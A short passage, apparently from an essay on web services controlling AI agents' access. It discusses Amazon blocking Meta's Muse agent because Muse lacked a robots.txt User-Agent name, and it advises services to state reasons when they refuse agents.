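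These finer controls often depend on an identity signal. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon relied on its conditions of use against Muse partly because Muse had no User-Agent name to list in robots.txt. If Muse had used its own name, Amazon could have asked it to stay away from certain pages and left the rest open. Amazon might still have blocked Muse everywhere, since it had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether.

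Services should also explain their refusals. In a diagram, Loosemore tells services to say no "politely, with a reason". An operator can then correct a wrong clock, and a customer whose assistant was refused knows to place the order by hand.
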